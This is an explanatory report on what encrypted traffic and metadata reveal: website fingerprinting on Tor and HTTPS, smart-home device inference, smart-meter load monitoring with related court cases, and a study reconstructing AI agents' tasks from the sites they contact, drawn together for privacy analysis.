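Tor has added a feature called Conflux that splits a user's traffic between two guards, which makes it harder for either guard to identify the sites the user visits. Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score fell to 0.38 when the attack had traffic from only one of the two paths. A guard with a faster connection than the other recovered most of that loss, because Tor sends more traffic over the faster path. Conflux doesn't protect against an internet provider, which sees both paths.

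### Why the laboratory is easier

**The size of the web.** The more pages an observer monitors, the more of them will resemble each other or some unrelated page. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that this is why monitoring five sites was so much easier than monitoring 100. The number of other pages on the web matters less than people once thought. Wang points out that researchers who tested against a larger web usually also made the target pages rarer, then attributed the effect of rarity to size. When he kept the proportion of target pages constant, precision did not fall. Training on more background data can even help, because the classifier learns what to ignore. Shadbeh and colleagues increased theirs from 2,000 traces to 20,000 and cut the false-positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2%, at a recall of 90%.

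Precision falls as visits to target pages become rarer. At that false-positive rate of 0.2%, Shadbeh and colleagues' precision was 80% with 100 other visits for every target visit. With 1,000 others, the precision formula gives about 30%. In the traffic of a whole company or town, visits to pages about one disease may be even rarer than that.

An observer can reduce false matches by flagging only the clearest ones. Wang tried this on 100 pages that each accounted for one visit in 100,000. The best earlier method had a precision of 1.4%, and his adjustments raised it to 78% while allowing recall to fall as low as 20%. He used laboratory recordings, so precision would probably be lower in the field. Low recall also gives people limited protection, because many return to the same pages. Someone who reads about a treatment for weeks gives the observer many chances to detect a visit.

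Laboratory recordings usually contain one page, from its first byte to its last. A person who opens three tabs at once mixes three traffic patterns together, and the classifier has to separate them before it can recognise any. Most of the methods that Deng and colleagues tested performed poorly on mixed traffic. An agent that fetches several search results at once would mix its traffic in the same way. Many real connections also carry only fragments of a page. Jansen and colleagues found that half the connections in their genuine Tor data carried no more than about 10 kilobytes, whereas over 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes.

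News sites change hourly and most others change eventually, so a classifier becomes less accurate over time. In Shadbeh and colleagues' test, Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell from 95% to 58% over six months. Its precision fell less, from 99% to 84% at ten to one, so an out-of-date classifier's errors are mostly missed visits, not false reports. The observer can fix much of this by recording the pages again, which takes little work for 100 pages but a lot for a million.

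Jansen and colleagues reviewed 28 collections of Tor recordings and found that they consisted mainly of popular home pages. People often arrive at an inner page from a search engine, as research agents do, and a classifier trained only on home pages may not recognise the site. If the observer records the inner pages too, they look alike, because they share a template and often the same scripts and logos. *Towards Fine-Grained Webpage Fingerprinting at Scale* (Zhao, 2024) reports that the accuracy of existing methods on Tor drops sharply when they have to tell apart the pages of one site.

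### Without Tor, the question is which page

Few people use Tor, and few agents are likely to. Someone monitoring an ordinary connection can usually see the site's name, which for a multiple sclerosis charity is enough to reveal the visitor's interest. But the name Wikipedia, Amazon or Reddit reveals almost nothing about a visitor's interests. On those sites, the private information is which page the visitor opened.

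Ordinary encryption protects that choice worse than Tor would, because an observer can see packet sizes and can distinguish the connections to different servers. In the strongest recent test, *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (Cebere, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pages from each of Amazon, the BBC, Reddit, the course provider Udemy and Wikipedia, and loaded each page 500 times over HTTP/2, the protocol that carries about 60% of browser traffic. On all five sites, several classifiers had an F1 of at least 0.9, compared with about 0.01 for random guessing. On Amazon and Wikipedia, much of the identifying information came from images.

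Encrypting site names would barely help. Cebere and colleagues measured how much the sequence of server names alone revealed about the page, and the F1 was 0.10 or less on four of the five sites and 0.74 on Reddit. Nearly all the information was in the size and timing of the data.

This was still a closed-world test with only 100 candidate pages per site. Cebere and colleagues also saved a copy of each page and replayed it between their own client and server, so prices, adverts and headlines never changed. They chose the closed world to give the observer the best possible chance, so their scores are best read as an upper limit.

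Larger tests suggest that the scores might fall as the number of possible pages grows. According to *A Survey of HTTPS Traffic and Services Identification Approaches* (2020), Miller and colleagues had identified pages with 89% accuracy among 500 on the same encrypted site. In *Adaptive Traffic Fingerprinting*, Mavroudis (2020) used 100 cloud machines to record live visits to thousands of Wikipedia articles. The classifier's first guess was right for 58% of visits when there were 500 possible articles, and for 35% when there were 6,000. Even then, the right article was among its twenty best guesses more than 90% of the time. The classifier did about as well on articles it had not seen in training, once it had sample recordings of them for comparison.

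Wikipedia has millions of articles, so an observer with no idea what the man was reading would probably fail to identify the page. An observer who already suspected multiple sclerosis would need to check only a few dozen articles, which is much closer to the conditions under which fingerprinting works. That observer would also have to rule out every other article the man might have opened, and a closed-world test does not measure this.

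Browsers and websites could make this harder by adding dummy data, splitting requests or changing their timing. Cebere and colleagues estimate that an observer could not narrow the 100 pages to fewer than 26 on four of the five sites when the browser used older defences they had adapted to HTTP/2. These defences add data and slow page loading, and the best settings differ from site to site.

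## What does smart-home traffic reveal about a household?

A smart plug can only turn something on or off, so someone who knows that a burst of encrypted data came from one also knows roughly what happened in the house. Website fingerprinting is harder, largely because a web browser can open any of millions of pages.

Most smart-home devices, such as connected cameras, lights and door locks, do one job and contact a handful of servers, usually their maker's, so the destination often identifies the device. They send little data until somebody uses them or walks past, so a change in their traffic often marks an event in the home. By contrast, a laptop's traffic could come from work, shopping or a film, so it is hard to tell what caused a sudden increase.

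### Four devices in a laboratory

*A Smart Home is No Castle* (Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster, 2017) showed that an observer needs little information to learn about a household. The researchers, at Princeton University, connected four popular devices to a laboratory network and recorded what an internet provider could see. All four devices encrypted their traffic, but domain look-ups immediately identified some of them. The Nest camera, formerly called Dropcam, contacted servers under dropcam.com, for example. The researchers then plotted how much data each device sent and received while somebody used it.

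| Device | What changes in traffic revealed | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sense sleep monitor | When the user went to bed and got up | Whether the user was asleep or just lying there |
| Nest security camera | When the camera was streaming live video, and when something moved in front of it | The picture |
| WeMo switch | When somebody switched an appliance | Which appliance, and whether it was now on or off |
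| Amazon Echo speaker | When somebody asked it a question | The question |

The sleep monitor's traffic peaked when the user went to bed at 12:30 am, got up briefly at 6:30, and got up for the day at 9:15. Recordings from other nights had similar peaks. An internet provider can already guess bedtimes from a drop in phone and laptop use, but the guess goes wrong if people in the house sleep at different times or leave a computer downloading overnight. The monitor's traffic removes most of that uncertainty.

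This was a demonstration and produced no error rates. The camera watched a black square change position on a white screen every two minutes, and the Echo answered the same three questions three times. Activity in a real living room would be less regular.

Sometimes an observer learns the most sensitive fact just by identifying a device, before anyone uses it. In *Spying on the Smart Home*, Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues (2017) note that owning a connected blood-sugar monitor effectively reveals diabetes, and a connected pacemaker reveals heart disease. In their tests, domain look-ups alone identified four of seven devices. Look-ups from the other three pointed only to a manufacturer or a cloud company, though the combination of servers each device contacted might still be distinctive.

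### From devices to people's movements

Acar, Fereidooni and colleagues (2018), in *Peek-a-Boo*, tried to automate the whole inference, from raw traffic to what a person was doing. They used 22 products, including cameras, plugs, motion sensors, a door lock and bathroom scales. Their observer was within wireless range, like a neighbour, and could not see which servers the Wi-Fi devices contacted. The work had four stages:

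1. Identify the device. Accuracy was 93% for devices that used ZigBee, a low-power radio standard. For Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices the team relied on earlier published results.
2. Detect that the device is doing something. The average F1 was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the classifier. Some devices scored below 0.7 with one of the classifiers, while the lock scored a perfect 1.0.
3. Work out what the device is doing, such as switching on or showing live video. The average F1 was 0.94 on 126 recordings that the classifier had not seen.
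4. Infer the person's activity from several devices together. Accuracy was 100% for operating a device from inside the home, operating one from outside, and being at a particular spot. It was 93–95% for walking through the home, coming or going, and opening or closing a door or window.

The perfect scores rest on little evidence, because the final test used only two recordings of each activity. Fifteen people supplied the training data by acting out set routines, with one person using the devices at a time.

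Acar and colleagues also warn that an observer has to get every stage right. If each stage were right 94% of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 78% of the time. False alarms could be a bigger problem. One of the three harder activities had a false-positive rate of 12%. At that rate, an observer who checked every five minutes for something that happens four times a day would get about 34 false reports a day.

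### What has held up since

*Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) notes that most of this research assumes a skilled observer, labelled training data and a carefully controlled test home. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions, mainly for identifying devices.

The largest collection of data from real homes comes from IoT Inspector, a program that volunteers run to see what their devices are doing. *What's on My Network?* (Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues, 2025) used its records of more than 60,000 devices in over 6,000 homes to train a language model to name each device's maker. The model scored 98.69% across 2,015 makers, but that figure overstates its accuracy because other language models supplied the labels and the team gave credit for plausible answers that did not match them. Only 70% of answers matched exactly, though many of the mismatches were different names for one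 company, such as Nest and Google. A better guide is the model's 93.2% accuracy on 245 devices that experts had labelled by hand.

The program runs inside the home, where it can read each device's hardware address. The first part of that address usually identifies the manufacturer, but an internet provider does not normally see it. Without this part of the address, accuracy on the hand-labelled devices fell from about 93% to 68%. Without the server names, it fell to 81%, so encrypting those names would give some protection.

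A maker's name also reveals less than a device's type. Google sells both cameras and thermostats, but only the camera's traffic reveals when something moves. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the type may be easier to infer when the maker has a narrow range, as Roku does.

Recognising the exact type of device in a new place, or a year later, is harder. In *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications*, Maali, Alrawi and McCann (2025) re-implemented ten published methods and tested them on 90 devices in British and American laboratories. They gave each method a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Training a method in one country and testing it on the same products in the other reduced its score by 7.5% to 74%. The smallest drop was for a method based on domain look-ups, but its score fell by 29% when the training and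 testing countries were swapped.

In tests by Maali and colleagues, scores fell by as much as 86% over a year. The largest falls are poor evidence of how well the methods last, because they came from neural networks that had memorised their training data and did just as badly on new recordings made under familiar conditions. The score of the method that lasted best fell from 0.89 to 0.67. Maali and colleagues also tested sampled traffic, because large networks often record only one packet in a hundred or fewer. Sampling reduced scores by 70% on average, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to use it to monitor many homes.

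Better methods may recover some of the loss. In *Generalizable IoT Traffic Representations for Cross-Network Device Identification*, Sivanathan, Warren and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on unlabelled traffic, then trained a simple classifier to recognise device types. Using more than 18 million records from 2016 and 2025, they report F1 scores above 0.9 and more stable results when the method is used in a different laboratory. But besides size and timing, their method uses the first bytes of each connection, which can include the unencrypted site name.

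*Backend-Service Fingerprints*, by Azizi, Okui and colleagues, identifies types of device from the brief connection summaries that internet providers can collect routinely. A provider gathered the summaries from a test laboratory over two and a half years. F1 was about 0.94 with 18 types of device, but only 0.73 in a later collection of 52 types, even after the team excluded four whose behaviour had changed. Most errors confused products from the same maker. Some of these hardly matter for privacy, since mistaking one camera for another still reveals that the household has a camera. The method also requires records to be grouped by device, which a provider usually cannot do because a home router gives the whole household one address.

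Most of these newer studies test only whether traffic reveals which device is present. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* also tests whether a casual observer with ordinary hardware and simple scripts can work out what residents are doing, but it covers a single household, so it can't show how well this would work across ordinary homes. The link between a known device's traffic and an event is probably still strong, because it comes from how the device works. In 2017, for example, the WeMo switch contacted its server even when somebody pressed its physical button, so that the phone app could show the right icon.

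### What it costs to hide the activity

The Princeton group also tested defences. Blocking the devices from the internet stopped three of the seven from working and limited the functions of the other four. A VPN merges the household's traffic into one stream, but this conceals little if the home has only one device, its devices are active at different times, or one camera sends far more data than everything else.

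Traffic shaping can do better by changing the size and timing of data to hide its pattern. In its simplest version, a box in the home sends packets of equal size at a constant rate all day and night. It delays real data when there is too much and adds dummy data when there is too little, so the traffic rate contains no information about what anyone is doing. Apthorpe and colleagues found in 2017 that 40 kilobytes per second of extra data was enough for a home with audio or video devices, and 7.5 was enough for a home without them. They judged this practical because the higher figure was under 2% of the average US upload speed, and the largest US and Canadian providers had monthly data limits of one terabyte.

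A year later, the same group reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping*, Apthorpe, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that common defences either concealed too little or used too much data. They again put constant-rate shaping at about 40 kilobytes per second, but now called the resulting 104 gigabytes a month excessive for all but the most generous data plans. They said widespread adoption would also burden internet providers.

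The two papers differ mainly in what they compare the defence's data use with. For a household with a one-terabyte limit, 104 gigabytes is about a tenth of the allowance, while a household with a 100-gigabyte plan could not use the defence. The 2018 paper also included an alternative that used much less data. Its conclusion is the better guide to what many people would adopt, though the 2017 conclusion was reasonable for the homes it considered.

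The alternative, "stochastic traffic padding", adds decoys at random. Whenever somebody uses a device, the system reshapes the traffic into a standard burst. It sends identical bursts at random times when nobody is using anything. The observer sees every burst but cannot tell which are real. If *p* is the chance of real activity in a given period and *q* is the chance of a decoy in a period without any, the share of bursts that are real is:

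share real = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

This is the precision formula again, with perfect recall and a false-positive rate that the household chooses. A household therefore needs few decoys to hide rare activity. If real activity occurs in 1% of periods and decoys in another 1%, an observer who takes every burst for real activity is wrong about half the time. If the household raises the decoy rate *q* to 9%, only about one burst in ten is real.

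Apthorpe and colleagues replayed 12 hours of ordinary traffic from an Echo, a sleep monitor and a switch through the system. The devices sent 1.07 to 1.68 times their normal data when half the bursts were false, and 1.44 to 6.17 times when nine in ten were. In both cases, this added only tens of megabytes a month.

The saving weakens the protection. An observer still knows that nothing happened during any period without a burst. Outside knowledge also helps the observer, since a burst from a sleep monitor is more likely to be real at midnight than at noon. The observer can also spot decoys that appear in the wrong order, such as a dryer running before a washer. Padding does not hide server names, so the group's system also sends all traffic through a VPN. When the system runs on the home router, it does not protect against a neighbour who can pick up the devices' wireless signals.

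### Where an agent resembles a smart-home device

Identifying a smart-home device's type often reveals what it is for, and the same is true of a specialised agent. Suppose the man with multiple sclerosis used an agent sold only to help patients manage that disease. Contact with its server would reveal about as much as a connected blood-sugar monitor does, whatever he asked it. Later traffic would show how often he used the agent, and decoy traffic could obscure that without hiding which agent he had. Encrypting the server's name would help hide the agent, unless an observer could recognise it from its traffic pattern.

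A general-purpose agent running in a provider's data centre is more like the Echo, which Apthorpe and colleagues describe as an audio interface to a search engine. An internet provider can see when somebody uses it, but cannot tell from the type of service whether the request was about a disease or a holiday.

The comparison with smart-home devices fails for a general-purpose agent that browses from the user's own machine, because an observer learns more from the sites it visits than from its type. An observer can buy a smart plug and study its few possible actions, but this wouldn't work for the agent because its traffic changes with every task. For the same reason, it would be hard to write a narrow profile of permitted behaviour for the agent, like those that some home routers enforce on light bulbs.

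## What do electricity meter readings reveal about a household?

An electricity meter records far less than an internet provider can. It records only the total electricity use of the whole house, with no site names, server addresses or separate stream for each device. Load monitoring means working out from that total which appliances are running. How well it works depends heavily on how often the meter takes a reading.

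Suppose a home is using 300 watts at seven in the morning. At 7:02 its use jumps to 2,300 watts, stays there for three minutes and drops back to 300. The extra 2,000 watts suggests a kettle. An electric heater can draw as much but usually runs for longer, and a fridge draws far less. If the jump comes at about seven on weekdays and nine on Saturdays, it also suggests when somebody gets up.

### Hart's monitor and his warning

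Load monitoring dates from 1984. George Hart explained the technique he had invented, and warned how people might abuse it, in *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989). Electricity companies wanted to know how customers used their appliances, but finding out meant entering homes and putting a sensor on each appliance. Hart's monitor fitted between the meter and its socket, or out of sight on a utility pole, and needed no help from the residents.

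The monitor looked for sudden steps in total power use. A 1,000-watt hair drier raises the total by 1,000 watts when it turns on and lowers it by the same amount when it turns off. The software grouped steps of similar size, on the assumption that each group came from one appliance, and then used their timing to identify the appliance. For example, an electric stove burner on medium heat switches fully on and off every few seconds, while an oven does so over minutes.

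In three homes, the prototype reported 75–90% of the times that appliances it had identified turned on or off. The identified appliances included irons, dishwashers and a garage door opener. The prototype could not track appliances that use little power, vary their power smoothly or stay on all the time. The article gives no false-positive rate.

The monitor also revealed details unrelated to energy research. Hart noticed that one resident seemed to shower at noon, which the household confirmed. In another home, a water bed's heater ran for shorter periods when blankets covered the bed, so he could tell when somebody had made it.

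He feared that police would use such records to check alibis, that burglars would use them to time break-ins, and that governments would use them to find a dissident's printing press. He wanted the law to make electricity use as private as a phone call. He thought asking customers for consent would not be enough, because a typical customer would not understand how much the readings could reveal. He also pointed out that a battery charging and discharging at random would defeat the monitor, and that the people a court most wanted to watch would probably be the first to install one. Agent identifiers can also be defeated, probably first by the same kind of people.

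### What later studies have inferred

The easiest thing to infer is whether anyone is at home. Yilmaz and Siraj (2020), in *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this straightforward, because people use more electricity when they are in. In 2013 Wilhelm Kleiminger and colleagues tested it on five households over about eight months, with a reading every second, and were right more than 80% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if a home is occupied 75% of the time, always guessing "occupied" would be right 75% of the time.

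Less frequent readings can still reveal what kind of household it is. *Revealing Household Characteristics from Smart Meter Data* (Beckel et al., 2014), by far the largest of these studies, used half-hourly readings from 4,232 Irish households over a year and a half. A classifier trained on these readings estimated facts about the residents, the building and the appliances, such as whether somebody lived alone. It was more than 70% accurate for many of these characteristics and more than 80% accurate for some. These scores, too, have to be compared with a simple guess, and the classifier would still describe one household in four or five wrongly, but an advertiser or insurer could find that accurate enough.

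Ulrich Greveler and colleagues reported in 2012 that meter readings taken every two seconds could reveal which television channel or film someone was watching. Some screens use more power for bright scenes than for dark ones, so a film produces its own pattern of power use. About five minutes of viewing could be enough if other appliances didn't interfere much. As with website fingerprinting, the observer needs a recording of the right film to compare the pattern with. The demonstration doesn't show how often this would work in ordinary homes.

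A method tuned to one house may fail in another because, for example, their kettles can draw different amounts of power. Jack Kelly and William Knottenbelt (2015), in *Neural NILM*, trained neural networks to recognise five appliances and then tested them on a house left out of the training. The networks worked well on that house and outperformed older methods. Michele D'Incecco and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, found that a trained network worked directly on homes similar to those in its training data, but needed further training for very different homes, such as some in another country. Methods for identifying smart-home devices also worked less well when researchers moved them between Britain and America.

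### How much the reading interval matters

A 2,000-watt kettle running for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours of energy. A meter that reports every 15 minutes adds this to everything else the home used in that interval. The reading would be the same if the 0.1 kilowatt-hours had come from a 1,000-watt hair dryer running for six minutes, or from 400 watts of lights and computers running for the full 15.

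| Interval between readings | How the kettle appears | What the readings can support |
|---|---|---|
| One second | A jump of 2,000 watts lasting 180 readings | Which larger appliances are in use and when; at about two seconds, sometimes what is on television |
| 15 minutes | 0.1 kilowatt-hours, the same as 400 watts throughout | Whether anyone is home, daily routines, and appliances that run for a long time |
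| One day | 1% of the total for a home that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day | Days away, or a large change in the household |
| One month | About 0.03% of the total | Unusually heavy or light use |

The daily and monthly rows are based mainly on arithmetic, not tests. A rough rule for shorter intervals comes from *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, in which Günther Eibl and Dominik Engel found that appliance detection starts to decline once the interval exceeds half the time the appliance is on. That threshold is 90 seconds for the kettle, two hours for a car that charges for four hours, and six hours for lamps that stay on for twelve.

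Longer intervals therefore hide brief events much better than lasting ones. Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2020) likewise note in *Smart Meter Data Privacy* that a precise account of appliance use requires very frequent readings, but infrequent ones may still show whether someone is home, and may even point to an illness or disability. If an overseer kept only hourly totals of an agent's traffic, those totals would hide individual page loads but still show that the agent ran for six hours every night.

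The same meter may produce records at several intervals. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2018), an earlier review by the same three researchers, lists meters that can take a reading every 1, 5 or 15 minutes. It also describes the British arrangement, in which a meter sends half-hourly readings to the electricity company but can update a display inside the home every 10 seconds. Residents can therefore see when the kettle goes on, but the company's data is much closer to what Beckel and colleagues used. The European Union recommends readings at least every 15 minutes, and the review predicts that grids with more solar panels and electric cars will need them more often.

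Farokhi (2019), in *A Fundamental Bound on Performance of Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, proved that there is a limit to how accurately anyone can tell when appliances started. For a single appliance and normally distributed noise, and a method that does not systematically guess too early or too late, the limit is:

expected squared error in the start time ≥ σ² / Σ *f*′(*t* − *τ*)²

Here σ² measures the noise, which includes meter errors, any noise added for privacy, and small appliances that nobody is trying to identify. *f*′ is how fast the appliance's power is changing, *τ* is when it started, and the sum runs over the times *t* at which the meter takes readings. A reading taken while the kettle is drawing a steady 2,000 watts adds nothing to the sum, because it would be the same if the kettle had started a few seconds earlier. Only readings taken while the power is changing help determine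 the start time, and frequent readings catch more of these changes. If readings are already frequent, doubling their number roughly halves the limit on the squared error. Doubling the typical size of the noise quadruples that limit.

With several appliances, the limit also depends on how easily an observer can tell their patterns apart. In an example with three invented loads, Farokhi found schedules under which no method could determine which of two loads had started first. He did not test the result on real households. The limit also applies only to working out when appliances ran, and only if the observer already knows their patterns. An observer who cannot tell whether the kettle went on at 7:02 or 7:10 may still be quite sure that somebody was home.

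### Why encryption does not help against the recipient

Most meters could encrypt their readings on the way to the electricity company, which would stop a neighbour or a hacker from intercepting them. The company would still see the readings, because it has to decrypt them to use them. In their 2018 review, Giaconi and colleagues call this the difference between security and privacy. Security separates legitimate users from attackers, but in the privacy problem the electricity company can be both. It needs the readings to bill the customer correctly, but it could also use them to work out when the customer goes to bed.

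An overseer of AI agents is in the same position. If the law required an AI company to send its users' logs to a regulator, encrypting the transfer would stop outsiders from reading the logs, but the regulator could still read them.

The remaining options are to give the recipient less data or to change the data. One well-studied method gives the company only the total for a group of homes. Suppose three homes are using 300, 2,400 and 500 watts. Their meters jointly generate random adjustments that add up to zero, say +700, −1,000 and +300, and report 1,000, 1,400 and 800. Each report is wrong, but they add up to the true total of 3,200 watts. The company can use this total to plan its supply without learning which home boiled a kettle. However, somebody who knows that two of the families are on holiday could still estimate what the third is using.

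Group totals also make the meters less useful to the company. Yilmaz and Siraj point out that the company cannot easily tell from a total that one customer is tampering with a meter to steal electricity. Finding a harmful agent is more like finding a thief than like planning supply. An overseer who saw only the combined traffic of 1,000 agents might learn that something was wrong, but would then need individual records to identify the agent responsible.

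Other methods have costs of their own. Adding noise to each home's readings makes them less useful for managing the grid and can make bills less accurate. A trusted intermediary could collect the readings and pass on only totals, but customers would then have to trust the intermediary instead of the company. A home battery can hide when people use power without falsifying any reading, because it changes what the home actually draws from the grid, but somebody has to buy the battery. (A meter can also work out the bill itself and report only the amount.)

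### Three disputes over smart meters

In 2009 the Dutch Senate rejected two bills that would have made smart meters compulsory. *Britain's smart meter programme* (Brown, 2014) attributes this to privacy concerns, but senators had other doubts as well. A speech published by the Senate (Eerste Kamer) lists information that the lower house had not had, including new studies of costs and benefits, the minister's admission that the hoped-for 2% energy saving was not certain, and a Tilburg University report on the plan's conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. Cuijpers and Koops, who wrote the report, later returned to the subject in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (2012).

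The Dutch rollout went ahead only after customers gained the right to refuse a meter. Even with that right, nearly three million households had a meter by the end of 2016.

The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns the local electricity company, which reads each home's meter every 15 minutes and keeps the readings for up to three years. Residents who objected could have a meter without a wireless transmitter, but it collected the same data. A residents' group sued, and in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting the readings was a search of the home under the Fourth Amendment, but a reasonable one that needed no warrant.

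The court relied on a 2001 case in which police had pointed a thermal camera at a house and inferred from the heat that someone was growing cannabis under lamps. The Supreme Court had ruled that this was a search, and the court thought Naperville's readings were at least as revealing. The city argued that residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy its electricity, but the court replied that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all". A government that collected agents' traffic might have a better argument, because most people can still manage without an agent, but that argument will weaken if agents become as hard to avoid as electricity.

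The court found the search reasonable because the city had good reasons for it, such as restoring power faster after a failure, and was not looking for crimes. The company's staff handled the data, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. The court did not examine how accurate the inferences were, because at that stage of the case it had to accept the residents' account of what 15-minute readings reveal.

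In Sacramento, California, the electricity company was already sharing customer information with the police. For more than a decade, according to EFF, police asked the publicly owned company several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers for signs of cannabis growing. The company looked for high monthly use and suspicious patterns in hourly readings, and gave police more than 33,000 tips. Hourly readings are less frequent than Naperville's, but frequent enough to show lamps that stay on for half the day.

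Many other things use a lot of electricity, and EFF, whose lawyers represented the people suing, does not report how many of the tips were right. One client, Alfonso Nguyen, says in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* that sheriff's deputies twice came to the home he shares with his elderly mother. The first time, one pushed his wheelchair aside to get in and search. The second time, they said the company had reported high use and accused him of growing marijuana, which he says he has never done. EFF also alleges that the programme targeted Asian residents. It says that a company analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighbourhood and that owners of Asian descent received more than 85% of the city's cannabis fines.

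Hart had warned of this use in 1989. Police normally learn of a crime and then look for a suspect, but when they search everyone's records, they find a suspected crime and a suspect at the same time, and the suspect then has to explain the readings.

The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that the company had broken a state law protecting the confidentiality of customer data. The law let the company help with an "ongoing investigation", and the company had printed those words on the form police used to request data on whole zip codes at regular intervals. The court ordered it to stop handing over names, addresses and usage by zip code unless there was an actual investigation. But the court rejected the claim that the programme violated the search-and-seizure clause of California's constitution, along with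 all claims against the city and its police chief. EFF disagrees with the constitutional ruling because the court overlooked the searching the company did for the police before handing anything over.

The order is therefore based on a statute about utility customers. It does not stop the company from collecting or analysing hourly readings, and it would not cover an AI company that searched its users' agent logs for the police.

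## What do the sites an agent visits reveal about its task and its user?

A list of the sites an agent contacts contains much more information than a meter reading. Jeong and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested how well an observer could reconstruct a user's request from such a list, and how much a week of lists revealed about the user. In their main test, the observer was good at identifying the kind of task but much less reliable at identifying its exact subject. The findings about users are weaker, because many of the facts the observer got right were easy to guess or deliberately written into the requests.

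### What the observer could see

The observer in the study could be a DNS resolver, an internet provider, a VPN company, a web proxy, or a firewall run by an employer or government. It could record site names, the order and timing of visits, and the amount of data transferred, but not the user's request, the pages or their full web addresses. For the man with multiple sclerosis, the observer would record that his agent had visited a patients' charity, but not that the agent had opened the charity's page on switching drugs.

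The paper's abstract mentions only IP addresses and timings, but the tests gave the observer site names. A name identifies a site more precisely than an address, because thousands of sites can share one address.

The lists were also cleaner than most observers could get. For the main tests, Jeong and colleagues took the names from the agent's own log of the pages it had visited. Someone watching the network would also pick up traffic from adverts, trackers and anything else the computer was doing. Among the agents studied, only AutoGen produced a record that included adverts and trackers.

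### Reconstructing the request

The requests came from FedWeb 2013, Session 2014 and Dynamic Domain 2016, three public collections made for testing search engines. One request was about traditional Swahili dishes, and another was about what makes a dehumidifier good value. The researchers set aside 20 requests from each collection for testing. An open-source agent called GPT Researcher carried them out and contacted between 65 and 78 sites per task on average. A separate language model, which had seen five examples of site lists paired with requests, then tried to write the request behind each new list.

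GPT-4 graded each guess by comparing it with the real request. It gave four scores between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (equivalent):

- **Function:** whether both requests have the same kind of goal, such as learning, comparing or planning.
- **Type of source:** whether they call for the same kind of site, such as a health database or a travel agency.
- **Meaning:** whether they are about the same subject, even if the wording differs.
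- **Level of detail:** whether any difference in how specific they are is small enough to preserve the meaning, as with "Italy" and "Rome and Venice".

The table shows average scores. Unless otherwise noted in a row, each test used the Session 2014 requests, GPT Researcher running on GPT-4-class models, and the full list of site names.

| Test | Function | Type of source | Meaning | Level of detail |
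|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.640 |
| FedWeb 2013 requests | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.540 | 0.695 |
| Dynamic Domain 2016 requests | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.430 | 0.545 |
| Agent running on open models | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.520 | 0.630 |
| AutoGen as the agent | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.495 |
| Browser-Use as the agent | 0.540 | 0.590 | 0.390 | 0.485 |
| Full web addresses visible | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.620 | 0.695 |
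| Only 10% of sites visible | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.485 |
| Only 2% of sites visible | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 | 0.315 |

For a private goal, meaning is usually the most important of the four. Suppose the man asked his agent to compare treatments for multiple sclerosis, and the observer guessed treatments for epilepsy. The guess would probably score close to 1 for function and type of source, because both requests compare treatments and need medical sites. But it names the wrong disease, which is the part he wants to keep private.

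### What "over 73%" means

According to the abstract, the method recovers "over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge of user prompts". This figure reflects the average scores for function and type of source, 0.770 and 0.735, not the share of requests the observer recovered. An average of 0.735 could come from 20 guesses that were all roughly right, or from about 15 perfect guesses and five useless ones. The figure leaves out the lower score for meaning, and requests in the Dynamic Domain collection scored below 0.73 on all four measures. Jeong and colleagues describe that collection as covering fields such as medicine, so it may be the closest of the three to the man's request.

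The guesses did less well on another measure. A language model scored whether an agent given the guessed request would do essentially the same task as one given the original. Although the model was instructed to be lenient, the average score was 0.415, on a scale where 0.1 to 0.4 meant only a loose connection and 0.5 to 0.7 meant the same general topic with some important drift.

The scores should also be compared with what an observer could guess from almost no information. With only 2% of the sites visible, or one or two per task, the observer still scored 0.345 for function and 0.410 for type of source, probably because requests to learn about something are common, so even a vague guess earns some credit. These scores are only a rough baseline, since a single site name can be revealing. Seeing the full list of sites raised the score above this baseline by 0.425 for function but only 0.245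 for meaning.

### What made a difference

Running the agent on open models gave almost no protection. A user may choose one for privacy and run it entirely on a laptop, but the agent still contacts dozens of outside sites.

The choice of agent made a larger difference. AutoGen and Browser-Use revealed less than GPT Researcher, probably because they browsed less widely. The adverts and trackers in AutoGen's record are unlikely to be the main reason for its low scores, since Browser-Use scored about the same without them.

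When the observer could see full web addresses, the score for meaning rose from 0.520 to 0.620, and the stricter judge's score rose from 0.415 to 0.600. A full address often contains an article's title. Content delivery networks and employers that decrypt staff traffic can see full addresses, but internet providers cannot.

Including the time of each visit did not consistently improve the scores. The function score fell slightly, to 0.725, and the meaning score barely changed. Timing would probably matter more to an observer who could not read the site names and had to rely on traffic patterns.

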